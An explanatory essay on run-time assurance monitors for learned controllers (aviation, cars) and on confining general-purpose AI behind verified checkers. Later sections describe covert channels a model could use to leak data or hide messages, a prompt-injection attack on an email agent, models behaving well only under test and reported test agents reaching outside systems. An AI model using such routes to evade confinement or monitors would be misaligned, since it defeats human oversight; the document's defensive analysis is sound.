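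Most of this analysis would also be necessary in a federated aircraft, because separate computers exchange data too. The need for it is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that partitioning lets engineers assure each program by itself than to the use of shared computers. Sharing may still increase the work, because a shared network makes it easy for designers to add channels that someone then has to analyse.

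Unlike the cost of the kernel, *CI* is also hard to spread over several projects. The Ariane 5 team reused units that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new trajectory made an old assumption false. If Rushby's guarantees worked in practice, engineers could keep the evidence for a program's neighbours whenever a new version of the program still met its guarantees, but they would have to recheck the assumptions for each new vehicle.

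## Assured monitors around learned components, 2001 to 2026

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. The usual Level A evidence is hard to produce for such software. Developers normally trace each requirement through the design to the code, but in a neural network that steers a vehicle, no particular group of the numbers set by training implements a particular requirement. Partitioning alone does not help, because any dangerous commands from the network would travel through a permitted channel.

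Engineers can instead put a small assured program on that channel to override dangerous commands. This is called run-time assurance, and the geofence on the HACMS helicopter was a simple example.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

In "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", Lui Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust, and proposed using a simple component to protect a system from errors in a complex one. Crenshaw (2008) describes this design, the Simplex architecture, as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

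Sha illustrated the approach with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a verified checker examines the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified program sorts the original list. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

A bad sort can be thrown away, but a vehicle cannot take back a command it has carried out. The checker has to step in while the simple component can still prevent an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts of such a system:

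- The primary controller does the job well but lacks assurance. It may be a neural network or a person.
- The monitor checks whether the system is about to become unsafe.
- The fallback is a simple controller that only has to keep the system safe.
- The switch decides whose command reaches the vehicle.

The standards body ASTM first turned this approach into guidance for drones in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), extends beyond unmanned aircraft. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. ASTM requires the assurance components to meet the level set by the safety assessment, so the monitor, switch and fallback belong to the certified core. The core also includes whatever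 separates them from the primary controller, because the controller could otherwise corrupt the monitor.

The primary controller still needs some evidence of its own. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites aircraft guidance suggesting that a Level C controller with a Level A monitor can achieve Level A overall. A neural network lacks even the evidence that Level C requires. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that run-time assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

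### When the fallback can still work

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no brakes can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules from then on. If *A* is the constraint set and *S* the safe set, then:

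- *S* ⊆ *A*
- if the state is in *S* and the fallback takes over, the state stays in *S*

The monitor must hand over control before the state leaves *S*. Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. With speed *v*, delay *τ* and braking *b*, the car needs:

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

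The monitor must act when the gap is 50 m, assuming the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller could be accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay, the car would need almost 57 m. The monitor cannot predict what the controller will do, so engineers have to allow for the worst command the car can carry out. They also have to allow for road conditions, because if rain halves the braking, the distance rises from 50 m to 90 m.

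Suppose the distance sensor reads 10 m too high. The monitor acts at a reading of 50 m, when the true gap is 40 m. The car covers 10 m before the brakes respond, then brakes over the remaining 30 m and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The monitor, the switch and the brakes have all worked as specified. The trusted computing base for "the car does not hit the obstacle" therefore includes the sensor, which has to be part of the certified core.

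If engineers can show that the error never exceeds 10 m, they can set the monitor to act at a reading of 60 m, although the car will then often brake earlier than it needs to. If they cannot put a limit on the error, they cannot show that any setting is safe.

A formula like this is rarely available for an aircraft near mountains. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback, starting from the state the next command would produce. It accepts the command only if the simulated vehicle breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill or, for an aeroplane, circling in clear air. The simulation takes processor time and becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

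With this method, the software that plans the escape does not need assurance and may be a neural network. The monitor checks each proposed plan and stores the last one that passed. If the planner then fails to find another, the vehicle follows the stored plan. The certified core therefore has to include the monitor, the stored plan and the equipment that carries it out.

### Switching and filtering

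A switch lets the primary controller run until the last moment and then replaces it completely. The sudden change can jolt passengers and strain machinery, and a simple switch may go back and forth between the two controllers at the boundary. Designers can prevent this repeated switching by keeping the fallback in control until some condition is met, such as a clear path ahead.

The alternative is to adjust the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. Engineers define a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then chooses the command closest to the one the primary controller wanted, subject to:

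rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

The filter lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, where *h* is large, but does not let it fall at the edge. The constant *α* sets how late and how sharply the filter intervenes.

For the car, ignoring the brake delay, *h* is the gap minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). Working out its rate of change gives a limit on the acceleration *u*:

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

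With *α* at 0.5 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the filter allows the following:

| Gap | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 0 |
| 60 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A switch would do nothing until the gap was 40 m and then brake fully. The filter is smoother, but it interferes earlier and must solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Doubling *α* would let the car hold 20 m/s until the gap was 60 m, with sharper braking afterwards. Both methods depend on the same knowledge of speed, distance and braking, so a filter does not protect against a bad sensor.

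### The F-16's automatic recovery

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the best service record, although the primary controller is a human. It continually predicts the aircraft's path through one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up. If that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

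In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at almost 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when an undamaged aircraft is flown into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths, but the 98% is a developer's claim about what the system can do. The count of saves is stronger evidence, although it leaves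 out crashes the system failed to prevent.

Before the system entered service, one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

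This record supports the architecture but does not show how it would perform with a learned controller. A trained pilot rarely flies at the ground by mistake, whereas a poorly trained network might approach the edge of the safe set every few minutes, giving a rare flaw in the monitor many more chances to cause an accident.

The system also relies on GPS and a stored map of the terrain, according to AFRL. The map can be checked before flight, which is a great advantage over recognising obstacles from camera images, but the system cannot avoid anything missing from the map.

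Adding more monitors creates conflicts between fallbacks. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to cross a geofence. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but the switch must prioritise one danger, and avoiding the ground may take the aircraft across the geofence. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that AFRL's team took this approach when it combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance. Hobbs and colleagues say that such integration greatly increases cost and development time.

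### A complex channel beside a possibly perfect one

Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities is generally the wrong way to estimate how much safer a simple second channel makes a system, because some situations are difficult for both channels. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will usually fail more often than once in a million demands.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities for two channels of a system is valid. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

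They assume the worst about B: if it has any flaw at all, it fails whenever A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and *p*B the probability that B is imperfect. Whether B has a flaw is a fact about its whole design. Once the two probabilities are known, it gives no information about whether A will fail this time. So:

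P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The result has several conditions:

- Either channel must be able to make the system safe without the other.
- B must be perfect with respect to what safety really requires, not just match its specification.
- The channels must not share a cause of failure, or engineers must count it separately.
- Assessors must have sound estimates of both probabilities. If doubts about one make them doubt the other, they cannot simply multiply their estimates.

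Littlewood and Rushby deal with the last two by adding a term *C* for everything that could defeat both channels. With *C* at 1 in 100,000, *p*A at 1 in 1,000 and *p*B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 reduces their product to 1 in 100 million, but the bound only falls to about 1 in 100,000 because *C* is unchanged. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to the problem of dependent beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, where they considered a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

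For a monitor beside a controller that runs continuously, the bound becomes a rate:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ *M* + *F* × *p*B

*F* is how often the controller does something dangerous, *p*B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures in anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. Suppose a learned controller endangers the vehicle once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying *F* by *p*B gives a rate of once in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor fails dangerously once in a million hours, the total rate is 11 times as high, and the sensor accounts for about 91% of it.

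These invented figures also fall far short of the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To meet that target with this controller, *p*B would have to be below 1 in 100,000, even with perfect sensors. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, though they hoped assessors would come to accept lower ones for highly assured software.

*F* is especially uncertain for a learned component. Engineers can estimate it by random testing only if the tests resemble real use, and a network trained on dry roads may fail much more often in snow. However, retraining the network changes *F* but not *p*B, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again.

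### The cost of false alarms

A monitor also adds a danger of its own, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add up the risk from both kinds of error:

risk ≤ *c*₁ × (rate of missed dangers) + *c*₂ × (rate of false alarms)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the harm done by one error of each kind. Suppose that once in 100,000 hours a car faces an accident that only the monitor can prevent, and that once in 1,000 hours the monitor brakes for no reason. It then brakes wrongly 100 times for every accident it prevents. If more than 1% of those false stops caused an equally serious rear-end crash, the monitor would do more harm than good.

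In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that a monitor treated as implausible and so as a sign of a faulty data bus, which triggered a reset. The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the reset.

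Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device measured the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its readings unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

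### Learned control and learned perception

Engineers can sometimes verify a small network directly. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that looks up its advice in a very large table. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, to replace the table. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual networks. They proved, for example, that under stated conditions a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had only five inputs, such as distance and speed, and the proofs took those inputs as given. Hobbs and colleagues write that learned systems are often too complex for such guarantees.

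Run-time assurance avoids that difficulty for control. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) places a learned component in the role that F3269 gives to a complex function. When monitors detect unsafe or unexpected behaviour, the system switches to a safe alternative. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but formal methods can ideally show that the architecture stops this from affecting safety.

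A monitor can also protect a vehicle while its controller learns by trial and error. Without a monitor, developers usually penalise unsafe actions during training, which makes them less common but does not rule them out. Researchers had not yet settled how best to combine training with a monitor when Hobbs and colleagues wrote.

The method is much weaker when the learned component supplies the facts the monitor needs. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent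 only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed hard braking for one second, a delay the developers had added to limit false alarms.

The car was travelling at about 19 m/s, so it had about 23 m left when the software recognised the danger. The brakes in the earlier example would have needed about 46 m. Uber's car had no assured monitor of the kind F3269 describes. A monitor that relied on the same predictions would have calculated the stopping distance correctly but still acted too late.

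A monitor with its own radar could have measured the gap without classifying the object. But it would brake constantly unless it could filter out road signs, bridges and parked cars. The more a monitor has to interpret the scene to avoid false alarms, the more it resembles the perception software it was meant to check.

As well as monitoring, EASA asks developers of machine learning components for what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the trained component works on new data. Developers also have to define the conditions in which the component may operate and check in service that it stays within them. This guidance, which EASA revised in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

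Learning assurance can make dangerous behaviour less common, which reduces *F*. It can also support a statistical claim about how often a perception system misses a pedestrian, but the braking calculation needs a firm limit on the sensor's error.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor can contain a learned component if the hazard can be stated in measurable terms, the sensing is trustworthy, a safe state is within reach and there is time to get there. The F-16 meets these conditions much better than a car in city traffic:

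| Condition | F-16 near the ground | Car near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | The recovery path meets the terrain | The stopping distance exceeds the gap |
| Trustworthy sensing | GPS and a map prepared in advance | Software must find people and predict their movements |
| Reachable safe state | A climb away from the ground | A standstill, if nothing hits the car from behind |
| Enough time | The system can recover at the last moment | A person may step out too close to the car |

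Many hazards fail the first condition before sensing becomes a problem, including most of those from language-model agents, whose harmful actions have no equivalent of a stopping distance. When one of the other conditions fails, designers can sometimes restore it by restricting the system. At 10 m/s, the car in the example needs only 15 m to stop, so a shorter-range sensor is enough and the fallback can start in time even when a pedestrian is much closer.

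## Whether hazards of general-purpose AI can be confined behind a small interface

A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that answers questions, writes programs and operates other software, rarely poses hazards as easy to measure as a car's stopping distance. Several researchers nevertheless propose treating it as engineers treat an unassured controller, by leaving the model unchanged and putting a small, thoroughly assured check between it and the world.

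The main reason to confine a large language model is that nobody knows how to produce Level A evidence for one at any price, whereas avionics developers partitioned their systems mainly to save money. Without confinement, developers have to rely on weaker evidence about the model itself or do without the model.

### The argument for confinement

The proposal rests on five premises:

1. Every harmful effect of the AI passes through the interface.
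2. A check can recognise the harm from what is visible there.
3. The checker, with everything it relies on, is small enough to assure.
4. When the checker rejects an output, the system can safely refuse or use a simpler fallback.
5. The outputs that pass are useful enough to justify having the system.

If all five premises hold, the certified core consists of only the interface, the checker and the fallback, however large or unpredictable the model is. Security engineers already required full coverage and a small checker when they described the reference monitor. General-purpose AI makes the other premises much harder to satisfy.

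Each premise can fail while the others hold, and fixing one often makes another fail. A checker that rejects every output needs only one line of code and never misses a harmful one, but it makes the system useless. A checker that could work out every consequence of an output might pass all the useful ones, but it would probably be as complicated as the model.

Where the argument breaks depends on what the AI produces:

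| Output | Example | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to a bounded machine | Charging a battery | Possibly none, if the hazard is measurable |
| Tool calls and data flows | Sending an email | Recognising harm in a permitted action |
| Code that runs elsewhere | A payroll program | Recognising harm that depends on other systems |
| Information for people | Medical advice | Coverage and recognition, because people carry out the effects |

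### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most general version of the proposal. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model.

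An output takes effect only if it passes the verifier. The verifier's check does not depend on how the AI produced the output, so nobody has to understand the AI's inner workings.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. On their 0-to-10 scale of verification methods, ad hoc testing is at level 1 and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where engineers can calculate how much of the system's behaviour a test has not covered. At level 9, engineers have a sound upper limit on the probability of failure.

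Any such limit is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for *n* steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the real system is then safe with probability at least:

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A system that takes ten steps a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is only 96.5%, even with a flawless proof. To guarantee aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, *ε* would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. A wrong model does not necessarily lead to harm, so the true risk could be far lower, but engineers could not count this toward the guarantee.

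Many critics think the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but as the calculation shows, it may also make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, but a verifier has to cover every output the AI might produce. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

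Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the model down is worthwhile because outsiders can then challenge it, but explicit assumptions may still be too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) writes that he likes formal verification and supports trying several approaches at once, as Dalrymple and colleagues do, but he thinks many papers on the subject substantially over-claim.

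### Leaks around the interface

The first premise, that every harmful effect passes through the interface, was a problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to stop the program from passing it to its owner. He listed ways the data could escape:

- The program stores the data in a file that its owner can read, or sends its owner a message.
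- It opens and closes a file in a pattern, and another program reads the pattern by testing whether the file is in use.
- It encodes the data in the bill for its services.
- It varies how heavily it uses the computer, and another program observes the changes in speed.

Leaks through a program's effect on the computer's speed are hard to eliminate. Lampson noted that if the program affects the speed at all, a suitable encoding can get information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

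Forbidding the program to call any other program would be impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. Lampson instead proposed a principle he called masking, under which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer calculates the bill from a published formula, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system has to enforce the customer's choices, for example by slowing the program down so that its timing reveals nothing.

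Masking requires the customer to determine the output in advance. This works for a bill, but it cannot work for a language model's answers, because a customer who could determine them would not need the model. The model could hide a message in its choice of synonyms and still answer the question correctly.

Enforcement also reduces performance. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". Heiser's group later developed time protection, which reduces the problem but needs processors that can reset their shared parts.

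Lampson's easier alternative was to limit how fast information can leak, which helps more when the secret is larger. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, while a terabyte of data, such as a large model's weights, would take about 250,000 years. Limiting the leak rate could therefore do a lot to stop a model from copying itself out of a data centre, but almost nothing to protect a password.

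Cruder boundaries also failed in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, and paused its largest planned training run of one type while strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic also disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems.

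These failures are strong evidence that developers cannot take coverage for granted, even on computers they control. They are weaker evidence against a small, verified boundary, since the boundary around the Linux partition on the HACMS aircraft withstood six weeks of expert attack. But that partition needed only a few fixed channels, while an agent doing realistic computer work needs many tools and often a network, and engineers have to assure every route these provide.

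A developer could present the evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for confinement would have to support all five premises. If even one agent reached an outside system, the claim of full coverage would be false, however good the checker was.

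### Commands to a bounded machine

The argument works best when the AI controls one machine with measurable limits. Dalrymple and colleagues write that engineers routinely produce safety specifications for automatic controllers, including specifications for preventing robot collisions. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme to develop mathematical assurance of this kind. The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, describes a form of run-time assurance in which engineers certify the combined behaviour of the controller, monitor and fallback.

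Suppose an AI decides when to charge and discharge a large battery on a power grid, and the hazard is overheating. Every command goes through one control unit. A checker compares the power and temperature with fixed limits, which takes a few lines of code. If either exceeds its limit, the control unit disconnects the battery. Nearly all profitable schedules stay within the limits, so the AI remains useful. All five premises hold if the temperature sensor is trustworthy.

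Now suppose the hazard is a blackout. The checker has to be much larger, because it needs a model of the grid, including other power stations and the demand for electricity. Disconnecting the battery may no longer be safe, because losing its power could cause the blackout. Two of the premises are now in doubt even though the machine and the interface are the same, so engineers have to make the argument separately for each hazard.

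Shortening the period that verification covers can make it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. For the battery, the checker might need to predict the grid for only the next 15 minutes.

This does not help when the machine's product outlasts the check. A DNA synthesiser makes genetic material to order, and Dalrymple and colleagues list a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals. A check against a list of known sequences could be small and reliable. They also propose an AI that verifies that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease, and the harm would occur in human bodies, which the machine cannot observe. In a footnote, they accept that even a perfect model of physics would not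 show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

A proof about a synthesiser's design applies to the machine in the laboratory only if the machine matches that design, with no altered chip or manufacturing defect. Ammann lists assuring buyers of this match among the programme's open problems. Solving it could require inspections as well as mathematics.

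### Tool calls and data flows

Language-model agents read emails and web pages and act on the user's behalf. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. CaMeL, a 2025 design, addresses this by surrounding the language model with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs step by step.

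Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Alice a summary of today's email, and one email contains planted text telling the assistant to send a confidential contract to a stranger:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the emails. It writes a short program: fetch today's email, summarise it, send the summary to Alice.
2. The interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source.
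3. A second model, which has no access to tools, writes the summary. The planted text may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that text from the user's inbox may go only to people the user named. Alice passes. If the address had come from one of the emails, the interpreter would block the message or ask the user.

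The interpreter checks only where the data came from and where it is going, so it does not need to judge whether a message is harmful. This makes the second premise much easier to satisfy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the design to companies, contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still cause the program to send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

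Like the military's *-property, the policy restricts the flow of data whatever the program does, and it creates a similar difficulty because every legitimate task that breaks the policy needs an exception. If a user tells the assistant to "do whatever the client's email asks", the planning model cannot plan the task until the email has been read. The system can refuse, which is safe but unhelpful, or ask for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests.

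Permitted messages can also do harm. The planted text might make the summary give the wrong date for a meeting, and the interpreter would deliver that summary, much as a partitioned computer delivers a false airspeed. The design offers little protection against a malicious user, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy. If the planning model writes a harmful program, only the policies can stop it.

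The trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the labels, the policies and the tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing the plans in Python, even in a restricted form, because some of its features make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. Errors are one example. Suppose a program processes a secret number and then fetches a public web page. If a negative number causes an error that stops the program, the page's owner can learn whether the number was negative by seeing whether a request arrives. As in Lampson's examples, information leaks even though no labelled data leaves the system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes a simpler language designed for security, with limited loops and explicit conditions. That would make the checker easier to assure but would restrict what the plans can do.

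### Code that runs elsewhere

The third premise holds best for program code. The proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on proofs being easy to check even when they are very hard to find. An AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a combination called proof-carrying code, and a separate checker examines the proof. One such checker, for the MetaMath proof system, has about 300 lines of Python, compared with roughly 10,000 lines for the seL4 kernel.

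They expect AI to make finding the proofs practical too. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but dividing a proof into parts shrinks the search. If a proof of length 2*n* splits into two halves, the AI has to search about:

2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ

With *n* = 20, that is about 2 million instead of about 1 trillion. The saving depends on splitting the proof at a good intermediate result, and choosing such results was an important part of the work on seL4.

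Tegmark and Omohundro go further than confinement. They do not expect powerful deployed systems to be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would learn how to do a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition also has an exact one-line specification, unlike most of what people want from a language model.

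The specification is the weak point for larger programs. An AI might prove that a payroll program pays everyone the contracted amount and never touches other files. But one of the program's ordinary requests to a bank's server might still trigger an unknown fault there. Ruling this out would require the world model to include the software on every machine the program might contact. Forbidding all network access would also prevent such faults, but the program needs the network to pay people.

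An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating C code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The verifier has to show that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. This doesn't require a general definition of harm, but the new program will reproduce any mistake in what the old one was meant to do.

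Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only provable safety is enough against a superintelligent attacker. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is right for a system that engineers have described completely, but a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find. A proof also covers only the hazards included in the specification, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

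Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also depends on a global standard under which all sufficiently powerful hardware blocks code that lacks a proof of compliance. Anyone with a powerful computer that doesn't meet the standard could run an unverified AI on it, so here the first premise depends more on governments and chip makers than on engineering.

### Information and persuasion

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined Oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The topics they considered include physical isolation, which questions are safe to ask, and the possibility that the AI manipulates the people who talk to it (LessWrong, *Oracle AI*).

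The hazards of general-purpose AI are hard to confine behind a small interface because people act on the AI's answers. A checker at the interface can examine the text, but not what a reader will later do with it at work, with money or among friends. For example, the same description of a medicine's side effects may help one patient and frighten another into stopping treatment.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A simpler measure, such as how often users complain, may track harm well until an AI optimises for that measure. The AI might then learn to give harmful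 advice that nobody complains about.

One proposal for handling unpredictable people is to list a set of possible behaviours and require the output to be safe for all of them. This works for a self-driving car because a pedestrian can move only so fast. For an AI that gives advice, the set has to include misunderstanding the advice and misusing it on purpose. If the set includes everything a reader might do, almost no text passes and the AI is useless. If it leaves some behaviours out, somebody has to justify the omission, and the guarantee is no stronger than that judgement.

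Defenders reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help people write better specifications by suggesting and criticising them. The first point is only partly true, because developers can train a model on people's ratings without defining harm, though this gives a weaker guarantee. AI assistance is promising, but if people accept specifications they do not understand, the AI that wrote them becomes part of the core that must be certified.

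Developers can also restrict the AI's answers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that communicates only with a theorem prover and can only add proved statements to a library. A wrong proof fails the check, and a refusal harms nobody. If the AI might hide messages in its proofs, developers can discard each proof after checking it and keep only the verdict. This is close to ideal confinement, but an AI confined this way can only prove theorems and can't serve as a general assistant.

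Another option is to move the check from the AI to the dangerous equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they do not want a few individuals to control facilities such as biological laboratories. They propose secure hardware that permits a dangerous action only under precisely stated conditions, whoever asks for it. The hazard then passes through a bounded machine again, where a check is much more likely to recognise it. This would protect a weapon or a laboratory even from a person the AI had convinced, but it would not protect an election or a lonely user, because persuasion can harm them without passing through any single device.

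### ARIA's change of direction

Dalrymple launched ARIA's programme, and its original thesis, from early 2024, was close to the full proposal. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could work in critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended uses.

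Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and it now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals for a small number of further projects in quarterly rounds. The current round closes on 31 October 2026.

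Ammann's reasons for the change concern politics and the pace of AI, so it is not evidence that gatekeepers cannot work. It does move the effort towards software, where engineers can often write a precise specification and a small checker can examine the result. Ammann hopes to expand later into energy, transport and medical devices, but says how quickly that can happen is an open question. She also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine.
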